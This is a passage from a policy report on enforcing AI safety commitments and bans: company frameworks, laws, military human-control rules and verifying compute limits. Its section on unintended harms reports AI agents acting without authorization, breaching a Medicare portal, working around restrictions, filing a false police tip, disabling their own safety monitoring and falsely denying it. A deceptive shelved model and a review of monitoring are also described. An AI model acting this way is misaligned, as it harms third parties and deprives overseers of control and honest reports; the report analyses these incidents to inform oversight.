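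The earlier model of who would sign an agreement supports part of this argument. In that model, a state joins if the restraint it gets from others is worth more than the benefits it gives up. A company that pauses alone may get no restraint from others, so even a short pause can seem not worthwhile. A commitment to pause if rivals do the same could give them a reason to cooperate.

It could also give every company the same excuse, because if each promises to be careful only while the others are, one careless developer can release the rest from their promises. Companies also have to judge how careful their rivals are, often from published documents, and each has a commercial interest in concluding that a rival has fallen short. A treaty with inspectors would give them better evidence, although it would have to overcome the secrecy problems that Coe and Vaynman describe.

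Critics also object that a promise to pause was valuable because it would apply when pausing was expensive. In a discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the online forum LessWrong, one commenter cited an earlier explanation of such policies, which said that developers would delay a model "if needed" until safeguards were ready. The commenter thought it would be odd to read this as meaning that they would delay only if others did. But the explanation also warned that voluntary commitments might bind responsible developers while others ignored them.

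Anthropic gave up its promise to pause before that promise was tested. It wrote that the situation it feared, in which it paused while less careful rivals moved ahead, had "not yet arisen". Two days later, Amodei publicly refused the Pentagon's demand to remove the company's limits on use. Competition could explain why Anthropic loosened its promise to pause, but it also had strong commercial reasons to give up its limits on use. One possible explanation for the difference is that the two limits affected only a small part of its business until the Pentagon retaliated, whereas a pause would have stopped its most important work.

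### How outsiders have scored the promises

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) assessed all 16 companies that had made those commitments. The researchers turned the eight commitments into a detailed scoring rubric and looked for public evidence that each company had met them. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was 53 per cent. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

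These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. A company with good security would score zero if it published nothing about it. Companies sometimes have good reasons to keep security measures secret, but outsiders then can't tell a well-guarded model from a poorly guarded one. The study is therefore stronger evidence about how hard the commitments were to verify than about how often companies broke them.

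In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a French nonprofit, scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have reached only 52 per cent. Almost none of the frameworks specified a capability level at which the company would pause development, so a company could follow such a framework fully and never have to stop.

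The AI Safety Index, from the Future of Life Institute, grades the companies' wider conduct. For its December 2025 edition, a panel of experts assessed eight companies on topics such as risk assessment, current harms and information sharing. Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and the other five grades in the D range. No company got better than a D for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe. The institute campaigns for tighter limits on AI. Its grades reflect both whether a company keeps its promises and whether the graders think those promises are good enough, so a low grade doesn't prove that a company broke a promise.

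### A shelved model and an outside review

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at the company, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

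This is good evidence that a company will sometimes delay a valuable product for safety reasons without a government order. Anthropic similarly restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview in April because of the model's hacking ability. But OpenAI ran the tests and set the standard, so outsiders could not tell how far the model had fallen short or whether OpenAI's framework required the delay. The delay was also short, ending when OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

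Withholding a model from release is a weaker restraint than not training it, because the weights still exist. The company can use the model internally, and someone could steal it. A deceptive model could also do harm inside the company. Anthropic's policy describes the risk of a model with access to sensitive systems tampering with the training of its successors or with the evidence used to judge their safety.

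Anthropic shared some of its evidence with outsiders. It had concluded that, as of July 2026, the risk of its models causing a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions was low. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, assessed this claim in *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in October 2026. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm. It gave less credit to the company's safeguards and alignment training.

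METR called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Under the July policy, the case for safety may at first "rely heavily on capability limitations", but developers will need other evidence as the risk becomes harder to rule out. Each more capable model weakens the argument from limited capability, which METR found most persuasive. If Anthropic's safeguards do not improve quickly enough to replace it, the company will eventually have to choose between delaying a model and accepting a risk it can no longer describe as low.

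The review shows that an outside group can check more than a company's public statements and publish criticism the company would not have written itself. But METR depended on Anthropic for access and had no authority to stop a release. Its role was closer to that of Britain's AI Security Institute than to a regulator's.

### Which promises were easier to check and keep

The early use rules were the clearest promises. A ban on "military and warfare" needed little interpretation, whereas deciding whether a model's risk is acceptable takes specialists and judgement. Capability promises became somewhat clearer when companies defined their thresholds, but most still left open what would happen after a model crossed one. The current military contracts are much less clear than the older use rules because they refer to what is lawful or to what counts as appropriate human control.

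Outsiders can sometimes detect a violation of a use rule because it involves a customer, and employees, victims or journalists may find out. They are least likely to detect one on a classified network, where it could matter most. They would find it even harder to discover that a developer had trained a dangerous model and kept it in-house.

Companies that abandoned use rules or capability thresholds faced criticism, and some lost employees, but customers and governments seldom punished them. The largest known penalty in these cases fell on Anthropic for keeping a use rule. In the deterrence model described earlier, the penalty for cheating must outweigh the gain. Here, the government instead offered contracts to companies that relaxed their rules and took contracts away from Anthropic, which did not.

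Both kinds of promise were easy to rewrite, though Google's pledge on weapons lasted longer than Anthropic's promise to pause. Anthropic publishes its older policies and marks the changes. By July 2026, it had issued nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, five of them that year. OpenAI removed its military ban in 2024 without announcing it. A published history makes weakening a promise more embarrassing, but doesn't prevent it.

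### When a promise becomes law

Some capability promises now have legal force. California's Senate Bill 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also report serious safety incidents and may not make materially false statements about their risks. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

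The California law does not specify how strict a framework must be, and a developer may weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law therefore penalizes a company for breaking its current promise but not for replacing it with a weaker one. The penalty is also small compared with the several hundred million dollars in revenue that Anthropic says it gave up to enforce its limits on Chinese customers. A company's legally binding promise may also be separate from its best-known one. Anthropic states in its July policy that it addresses the requirements of laws such as SB 53 in separate documents.

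An early dispute concerned the wording of OpenAI's safety framework. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. OpenAI had rated the model's hacking ability as "high", and the Midas Project argued that the framework therefore required extra safeguards against the model acting on its own. OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only if the model could also work autonomously for long periods. It admitted that the wording was ambiguous but said it had complied with the law.

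New York's RAISE Act is due to impose similar duties from January 2027, with penalties of up to $3 million for repeated violations. The European Union's AI Act goes further by requiring developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, regardless of their own policies. Many have signed a voluntary code of practice that explains how to comply. Under the code, a developer should go ahead with a model only if it judges the remaining risks acceptable, and may otherwise have to restrict or withdraw it. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

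These laws mostly strengthen the companies' promises about dangerous capabilities. No comparable American law requires a company to keep its usage policy when the government is the customer. Axios reported in April that Congress was far from passing limits on military AI, although campaigners hoped to add some to the annual defence bill. Until Congress passes such limits, they depend on contracts that the Pentagon can refuse to sign.

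## Can governments enforce bans on particular uses of AI?

The Pentagon can refuse a supplier's rules, but most people and companies that use AI have to obey the law. Many governments have banned particular uses of AI or discouraged them in official guidance, but few have made anyone responsible for noticing violations.

### What twenty jurisdictions have banned

Schwab and colleagues counted bans on particular uses of AI in their August 2026 study of twenty jurisdictions. Between 8 June and 30 July, five researchers searched official gazettes, statute books and regulators' websites, and found 101 laws, bills, guidelines and strategies that dealt with general-purpose AI. They used an AI model to help find and classify many of the relevant passages, and a researcher checked each one against the original text. Outside experts then reviewed the results for each jurisdiction. The study covers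 only civilian AI outside the United States and China.

Use bans outnumber capability bans in the study by nearly four to one. About half of the use bans are in binding law, compared with a fifth of the capability bans. About half of the use bans specify a way to detect violations, compared with two fifths of the capability bans.

These means of detection are often weak. Of the 127 prohibitions, 56 per cent give no indication of who would notice a violation. Among the rest, more than half rely on the regulated company or agency to monitor itself, 30 per cent name nobody, and only 14 per cent (about eight prohibitions) identify an outside monitor. Eleven jurisdictions have an AI safety institute or similar body, but none has assigned it to watch for violations.

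Absolute bans are the least likely prohibitions to name a means of detection. Of the 39 in the study, 27 name none, compared with about half of the other prohibitions. Schwab and colleagues explain that absolute bans are mostly in criminal laws and ethics charters, which rely on complaints and ordinary policing, while conditional bans tend to belong to regulatory systems that already have supervisors. A simple rule helps in arms control because rivals are already watching each other, but in domestic law the government has to assign someone to look for violations.

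Schwab and colleagues conclude that because most prohibitions address use, "enforcement waits on harm". This is true when a criminal clones someone's voice to commit fraud, since the police usually hear about it from the victim. It is less true when a ban also covers selling a product for the forbidden use, because an official who sees an advertisement for the product can act before any customer uses it. In Shavell's terms, such a ban penalises an act that comes before the harm.

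Capability bans avoid the wait only if someone runs the tests and knows which results count as failing. No prohibition in the study sets a capability level at which it takes effect.

The delay matters most for the gravest dangers, which these governments have barely addressed. Only one ban covers help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none covers offensive hacking. Bans are most common where the conduct was already illegal, as with sexual images of children, and governments only had to extend existing law to AI.

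The figures describe legal texts, so they do not show how often anyone enforces those texts. A text can also have more effect than its legal status suggests. A Japanese expert said that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey", although it has no legal force.

### The EU's prohibited practices

The largest group of binding bans in the study is in Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025. Three of its prohibitions show how much the exceptions can vary:

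| Practice | What the Act forbids | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion recognition | Using AI "to infer emotions of a natural person" at work or in education | Medical or safety reasons |
| Face databases | AI that builds or expands facial recognition databases through "untargeted scraping" of images from the internet or CCTV | None |
| Live facial recognition | Police use of "real-time" remote biometric identification in public places | Where "strictly necessary" to find certain victims or missing people, prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or locate suspects in listed serious crimes |

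Under the European Commission's guidelines, the ban on workplace emotion recognition prohibits a call centre from using AI to track anger in its employees' voices, but not in its customers' voices. An inspector who examined only the software therefore could not tell whether the company was breaking the law.

Police who want to use live facial recognition need a national law that allows it and approval from a court or independent authority. In an emergency, they can start using it and request approval within 24 hours. A regulator can check the paperwork. However, the exceptions let police keep the cameras and software, so they could break the rule without new equipment.

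The word "real-time" leaves more room for dispute. In March 2025, Hungary authorised its police to use facial recognition to identify people at banned events, which could include the Budapest Pride march. Civil liberties groups argued that this would violate the AI Act. That depended partly on whether police identified people during the event or from recordings afterwards.

National regulators enforce most of the prohibitions. They can fine a violator up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €700 million. If that company had a one in twenty chance of being caught, its expected fine could be as high as €35 million, which is probably more than it would gain by monitoring its employees' moods. For small companies, the limit is whichever figure is lower, so a firm with a turnover of €1 million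 would risk at most €70,000.

Many governments were late in naming their regulators, and no fine under Article 5 of the AI Act has become public. The closest precedents are the fines against Clearview AI, an American company that scraped billions of photographs from the internet to build a facial recognition database. European regulators imposed them under data protection law before the Act's ban took effect. France fined Clearview €20 million in 2022 and another €5.2 million the next year for failing to comply. When the Netherlands fined it €30.5 million in 2024, Clearview replied that it had no office or customers in the EU and that the decision was unenforceable. Even a clear ban with no exceptions is hard to enforce against a company that has no assets in the regulator's territory.

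The EU's newest prohibition has applied since 2 December 2026. It forbids AI "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs of people into fake nude images, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) adds that the prohibition covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

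Some nudification apps are easy to identify because they advertise what they do. But their operators are often small, anonymous and based abroad, so fines may not deter them. Governments can instead pressure the app stores, hosting firms and payment services that the operators depend on. San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 nudification websites in 2024, and several of the sites went offline.

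Use bans are harder to enforce against general image generators. In January 2026, the Commission opened an investigation of the social network X under another law, the Digital Services Act, after X's chatbot Grok had produced sexualised images of real women and children. Grok is a general-purpose chatbot, so a rule against apps built for nudification would not clearly cover it. To prevent such images, a company has to restrict what its model will generate for anyone, so enforcing the use ban against a general tool can mean limiting a capability.

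The ban also mainly affects suppliers. The AI Act generally exempts individuals who use AI for private purposes, so a teenager who makes a fake nude image of a classmate would fall under national criminal law instead.

### What the United States and China have agreed

The AI Act does not cover systems supplied exclusively for military purposes, and laws elsewhere often have similar exceptions. The main limits on military AI are therefore armed forces' own policies and governments' promises to one another.

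Treasury Secretary Bessent gave both a broad and a narrow description of the November 2026 understanding with China in the same interview, according to AsiaOne. He said humans should "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", using the Trump administration's preferred term for AI, short for "super intelligence". He also said, more narrowly, that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". An AI system that rerouted a supply convoy by itself would violate the broad version but probably not the narrow one.

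According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said that the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". This official Chinese account does not mention military decisions and confirms neither version of the meeting. Trump warned at the same talks that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

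The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons has a firmer basis because China and the White House both said in their summaries of that meeting that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This public agreement makes the limit harder for either government to deny later.

### What "involved" has to mean

A rule that a human must be involved could forbid a great deal or almost nothing:

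| What counts as involvement | What the rule would forbid |
|---|---|
| Someone switched the system on | Almost nothing |
| Someone can stop an attack after it starts | Attacks that nobody is supervising |
| Someone approves each attack | An AI launching an attack by itself |
| Someone approves each attack after checking evidence that does not come from the AI | Automatic approval of whatever the AI recommends |

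Armed forces already disagree about the third reading. In 2024, the Israeli magazine +972 quoted an intelligence officer who had spent about 20 seconds on each bombing target suggested by an AI system called Lavender. The officer described this as little more than a stamp of approval. Israel's military denied that it used AI to identify targets by itself and said its analysts had to examine each target independently.

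Twenty seconds may be enough to confirm that a ship is hostile when its radar signal and flag are already known, but it is not enough to decide whether to begin a war. For a rule requiring human approval to constrain a major operation, a specific person would need the authority to refuse, time to consider the evidence and a source of information other than the AI's recommendation. The system would also have to be unable to attack unless that person approved, because if it goes ahead when nobody objects, an overwhelmed or absent officer has the same effect as one who approves.

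US policy on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which leaves commanders to decide what is appropriate. The policy on nuclear weapons is stricter. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon promised to keep a human in the loop for "all actions critical to informing and executing decisions" by the president to use them. This covers the warning that a president receives as well as the final order. If it covered only the order, a human could still make the decision based on an AI system's false alarm.

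### How anyone could check

Even if both countries adopted the strictest definition, a rival would see only the attack, not who ordered it.

The pace of an operation gives some evidence of whether people reviewed each strike. If an army launches 600 strikes in an hour and has 30 officers approving them, each officer has three minutes per strike. A rival can count the strikes, but it would have to guess how many officers there were and how much they had reviewed beforehand. This method could therefore expose only extreme cases, where no plausible number of people could have kept up.

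Records might help settle disputes. Each army could log who approved an operation, when, and what information they had, then give the other side a *hash* of the log, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the log. After an accusation, the army could release the log and let its rival check it against the hash. A match would show that nobody had changed the log since the army shared the hash, but not that the log was originally accurate. Releasing the log might also reveal how the army plans its operations, which is the conflict between openness and security that Coe and Vaynman describe.

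A physical lock would be more reliable than a log. Armed forces have long used codes and keys to prevent one person from launching a nuclear weapon, and a similar lock could keep software from doing so. Relatively few weapons and people are involved, so each country can at least check its own compliance. Compliance would be harder to check in a major conventional operation, which may involve thousands of ordinary weapons and many levels of command. An AI system could also write the orders and send them through normal channels, and soldiers could turn the keys without knowing where the orders came from.

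Both governments might keep the understanding anyway, because leaders rarely want to give up the decision to start a war. In the earlier deterrence model, the gain from cheating would then be small, as it was with blinding lasers. The gain would grow if AI could respond to an attack much faster than people can. In wartime, either side might decide that waiting for a human had become too dangerous.

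An AI system could also attack by mistake, and the other side would have to decide quickly whether to believe that it was a mistake. In September 2026, China and the United States agreed to create a channel for discussing AI-related incidents and to sign a memorandum on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). Such a channel cannot verify that a human approved an attack, but it could keep one accident from ending restraint on both sides, as stray bombs on London helped to do in 1940.

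### The talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty that produced the ban on blinding lasers. Many now favour a "two-tier" design that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and restrict the rest. The version the International Committee of the Red Cross proposed in 2021 would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects users cannot adequately predict. It would also restrict where, for how long and against what targets armies could use the others.

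Governments still disagree about what they would be regulating. India wants to define autonomous weapons first, so that states know what a rule covers. Pakistan argues that autonomy is a capability armies can add to existing weapons, not a separate class of weapon. China said at the talks in 2018 that the term should cover only weapons with several extreme features, including that nobody can stop them once they have started. A ban on only those weapons would be easy to keep because few commanders would want them.

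Laura Bruun, a researcher at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, argues that negotiators can write a prohibition without first defining a class of weapons. Earlier agreements have prohibited functions, effects and uses as well as physical types of weapon. For example, the mine treaties cover devices that explode because of a person's presence, proximity or contact. Negotiators could similarly prohibit autonomous functions that leave people without enough control over the choice of target.

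Bruun notes that this might be the first arms control agreement to regulate how people make decisions instead of a specific technology. It would be as hard to verify as the US–China understanding, for the same reasons. Some second-tier restrictions would be easier to check. If a treaty banned autonomous weapons from cities, outsiders could see where a drone had attacked, although they would still have to show that no human had chosen the target. But the second-tier rules would be conditional, and armies have followed conditional rules less well than absolute ones.

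The convention's review conference in November 2026 failed to start treaty negotiations. According to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), Russia blocked the agenda on the first day and, at the end of the week, refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report. The states agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling its content or legal status. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the failure to opposition from Russia and the United States.

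Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in support of a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons halfway through the conference (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). That is seven times the 14 that backed a ban on landmines at the 1995 review conference, shortly before Canada moved that issue to separate talks. Supporters could now start separate talks too, or use the UN General Assembly, which decides by vote.

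A treaty adopted that way could create a stigma, but the states that blocked the negotiations could stay out. Bruun observes that the convention's outright bans mainly cover weapons that armies did not want. Armies do want autonomous weapons, and Ukraine and Russia both use drones with software that can follow a target after the pilot loses contact. A broad ban would now require them to give up equipment in the middle of a war.

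### When nobody intends the harm

All the rules discussed so far assume that somebody decides to use AI for a forbidden purpose. The main objection to relying on them, which Baker raised in 2024, is that an AI system can also do harm while performing a permitted task. In 2026, AI developers disclosed many incidents of roughly this kind.

In July, Britain's AI Security Institute and two leading developers each reported that AI agents had taken unauthorized actions against real systems and people during capability tests, according to Schwab and colleagues. The institute recorded 19 such events across ten evaluation runs.

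By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). In June, one of its agents broke into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of the breach until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

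Anthropic described similar behaviour in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Its model Claude acted on real websites without permission, and in most cases worked around a restriction instead of stopping. One of the company's smaller models, Claude Haiku 4.5, submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website, and the police marked it as spam.

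Bans on particular uses would have done little to prevent these incidents. Testing a model is a lawful use that safety advocates want more of, and the companies did not ask their agents to break into anything. Hacking laws usually require intent, which prosecutors would struggle to prove against a company whose agent acted on its own. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported in December that the European Commission planned to formally investigate both companies. But some lawyers argued in October that the AI Act's research exemption covers such tests, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026).

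A law could instead hold a company responsible for what its agents do, whether or not anyone intended it. This would give companies a strong reason to contain their agents, but the law would apply only after harm had occurred. Shavell argued that such liability also deters less when the damage could exceed what the company can pay.

The incidents do not show that a limit on capability would have worked better in every case. A cap on only the largest training runs might not have covered a smaller model such as Haiku, and a cap low enough to cover it would also have prevented much harmless use. The known harm was minor. Most of the evidence comes from the companies, so outsiders cannot tell how common such behaviour is or whether more serious cases remain undisclosed.

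### The case for regulating the context

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that rules belong mainly at the point of use. In *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property* (2024), they give the example of a model that writes an email, which could be ordinary marketing or the start of a fraud, depending on who sends it and what the link in it does. The model usually lacks this information, so training it to refuse suspicious requests will block some honest people and miss some criminals. An email provider can see the link and the sender's other messages, so it is better placed to stop the fraud.

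Narayanan and Kapoor's later essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), applies a similar argument to accidents and loss of control. They distinguish a system's capability from its power, or what it can change in the world. A very capable model with no access to a bank's payment system cannot empty an account. Engineers already limit the power of other software by giving each program only the access it needs, monitoring it and building in ways to shut it down. Narayanan and Kapoor want regulators to require more of these controls in dangerous settings. They oppose broad limits on who may develop AI, which they think would be hard to enforce and would concentrate the technology in a few companies, whose failures would then affect everyone.

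Regulating the conditions in which AI agents work would address the 2026 incidents better than a longer list of forbidden purposes. An agent without live internet access could not have sent a tip to the Philadelphia police. After investigating, Anthropic suspended that access for all its internal evaluations. A regulator could require the same precaution of every developer without limiting how capable their models become. The rule would apply regardless of the agent's task or anyone's intentions.

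A limit on agents' power would, however, work only if the restrictions held. In most of Anthropic's cases, the agents got around a restriction. In October, OpenAI described two cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken their own safety monitoring, and one of the agents then falsely denied it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). If more capable agents get better at defeating such controls, limiting their power will eventually require some limit on their capability too.

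Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to adopt AI slowly where mistakes are dangerous, which would leave time to strengthen the controls. That is plausible for hospitals and nuclear plants, which already have safety regulators, but less so for AI companies, which give their newest models access to their own code and computers before anyone outside has seen them. A regulator could enforce rules on that access only by inspecting the companies, and of the evaluation institutes that Schwab and colleagues studied, only the EU's AI Office can currently act on what it finds.

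## Could limits on AI training be verified?

To enforce a limit on training, inspectors would have to know where the world's AI chips are and what those chips are doing. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is the most detailed plan for this. It aims to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every kind of thinking. The drafters believe such a system could kill everyone, so their limits apply well before anyone could build one.

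### What the draft treaty would forbid

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training with less than 10²² FLOP | Free |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Only with approval, using techniques on an approved list |
| Training with more than 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of a model that predates the treaty | Banned above 10²³ FLOP |
| Keeping chips equal to more than 16 H100s in one place or network | Only at declared, monitored sites |
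| Research into better general-purpose AI or better AI chips | Banned or monitored |

A developer planning a run in the monitored range would have to submit its code, open its training data to supervised review and estimate how much computation the run would use. Inspectors from both the United States and China would then have to approve the run in writing at the training site. Either side could refuse, so a Chinese official could stop an American company from training a translation model.

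The chip limit supports the training limits. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, but in practice chips spend much of their time waiting for data. At half speed, sixteen of them perform 8 × 10¹⁵ operations a second:

10²² ÷ (8 × 10¹⁵) = 1.25 million seconds, or about two weeks

10²⁴ ÷ (8 × 10¹⁵) = 125 million seconds, or about four years

Scher and colleagues give times half as long because they assume less precise arithmetic, which the chips perform twice as fast. Under either assumption, someone with sixteen unmonitored chips could soon reach the lower threshold but would need years to reach the cap. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals would own enough to come under the rule.

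The limit on further training of existing models is easier to break. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP and had published the weights of many of them. Nobody can recall those copies, so the treaty would only forbid training them further with more than 10²³ FLOP. Sixteen chips would reach that limit in under five months without being monitored.

### Why the cap needs a ban on research

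Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed to reach a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, the sixteen chips would need less and less time to match what 10²⁴ FLOP can produce today:

| Years of further progress | Time needed on sixteen H100s |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4 years |
| 1 | 16 months |
| 2 | 5 months |
| 3 | 54 days |
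| 4 | 18 days |

A model that now takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train would fit under the cap in a little over four years. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven on its own.

The treaty's technical body could keep lowering the cap, but it would have to monitor ever smaller groups of chips, and eventually home computers. Scher and colleagues call research bans "normally a bad idea" but see no other way to keep the cap meaningful. Their proposed ban would cover research on better methods for training general-purpose models, ways of training across many scattered sites, and improvements in AI chips. Research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal.

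Critics can fairly object that a ban on research is harder to police than a limit on chips, which inspectors can count, because a researcher can work out a better algorithm on a whiteboard. Scher and colleagues reply that the research depends on few people. They estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Governments could track where these people work, interview them, place auditors in high-risk organisations, and offer asylum to whistleblowers. Most researchers want to stay within the law, so ending funding and publication would stop much of the work even without inspectors.

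That reply is stronger for large projects than for small ones. Scher and colleagues concede that a few people with ordinary computers could pursue an entirely different approach to AI. The precedents they cite are mixed. American law has treated nuclear weapons designs as secret from the moment anyone thinks of them, and biologists agreed in 1975 not to do certain genetic experiments. But the US government restricted encryption as a weapon until 1996, and strong encryption spread around the world anyway. Counting researchers also misses the work done by AI systems, which increasingly do some of the research.

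### Why limit computation at all?

The compute thresholds already in law, 10²⁵ FLOP in the European Union and 10²⁶ in California, trigger duties instead of bans. For example, a developer whose model exceeds the EU threshold must notify the European Commission but can still sell the model.

The cap in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty is a tenth of the EU threshold and a hundredth of California's. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, four of which specify thresholds. Two of those four, *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human*, would require a licence above 10²⁵ FLOP and ban training only above 10²⁷, a thousand times the draft treaty's cap.

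Setting a threshold for duties too low subjects harmless models to some unnecessary tests and paperwork, whereas setting one for a ban too low prevents anyone from building them. The two also need different kinds of checking. The EU can rely heavily on developers to report their own computation, because a company can hardly sell a model in Europe while hiding that the model exists. A ban can rely less on self-reporting, because a government secretly breaking it would have good reason to hide the training run.

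Training compute is a poor proxy for danger. A small model trained on biological data may be more dangerous than a much larger one trained to translate novels. Developers can also make a finished model more capable by letting it work longer on each question, which adds nothing to its training compute. Scher and colleagues accept the proxy because there is no way to predict a model's abilities, but they would test models trained in the monitored range. Their proposal would also let the technical body's director lower a threshold immediately in an emergency, for up to 30 days.

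These corrections would help if ordinary models became more dangerous than expected. They would help less with a specialised model trained with less than 10²² FLOP, because its developer would never have to report it.

### Following new chips

Koopmanschap and Barten, of the Dutch nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory, divide verification into three problems: stopping monitored sites from breaking the rules, making sure new chips reach monitored sites, and finding hidden chips. They found that existing proposals cover the first problem in much more detail than the other two.

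New chips should be fairly easy to follow because so few companies can make them. Only the Dutch firm ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all the processors, and three companies make the fast memory they need. Under the draft treaty, monitors would follow each AI chip from the factory through testing, packaging and sale to installation at a declared site. Any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Members could sell chips to one another but normally not to anyone else.

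Koopmanschap and Barten think this plan would work with today's supply chain. If monitoring failed, governments could halt production at a handful of plants. China is building its own chip industry, so its factories would need monitoring too. This is one reason the plan depends on Chinese membership.

Chip smuggling is the best available evidence of what can go wrong. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the US Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." He maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Huang explained that Nvidia sells chips to computer makers, which build them into larger systems and sell those to data centres and cloud companies (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *Computers Being Smuggled With Our Chips*).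 A chip can therefore change hands several times after Nvidia has checked its own customer.

Senators also questioned Huang about Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Mollman reports that US lawmakers worry about intermediaries in Southeast Asia and about Chinese companies using restricted chips remotely, which they can do by renting them over the internet, without smuggling.

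The scale of chip smuggling into China is uncertain. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that smugglers had probably brought in between 100,000 and a million H100s, but gave no source for the range. Senators pressed Huang on the numbers and routes, and *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026) discusses what his testimony left unanswered.

The smuggling is a serious failure for controls that mostly check a buyer at the time of sale. It is weaker evidence of how the draft treaty would perform, because monitors would keep tracking the chips and China would have agreed to help find any that went missing. But smuggled chips would already be in China when the treaty began, and smugglers have good reason to leave no records, so even the Chinese government may not know where all of them are.

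### Finding hidden chips

The draft gives governments 120 days to find all their large groups of chips and either move them to declared sites or place their existing sites under monitoring. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely. Officials would start by comparing compulsory declarations with the sales records of chip and server makers. They could also offer to buy chips, run sting operations against smugglers and interview the technicians who install cooling systems. Other countries would check the results with satellites, electricity records, spies, whistleblowers and inspections.

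These methods work best on big data centres, but breaking the cap does not require one. With chips running at half speed:

| H100s | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | What an observer might notice |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.3 days | Large cooling plant and a constant 10-megawatt load |
| 1,000 | 23 days | Cooling equipment like a hospital's or supermarket's |
| 100 | 7.6 months | Little, since the chips fit in a 12-metre container |
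| 16 | 4 years | Almost nothing |

Koopmanschap and Barten find that detection becomes much harder below about 10,000 H100s. In a test they cite, software searching satellite images for data centres found every one in the sample that could draw more than 10 megawatts and missed all the smaller ones. They would not rule out secret sites with between 10,000 and 100,000 chips if a government were hiding them.

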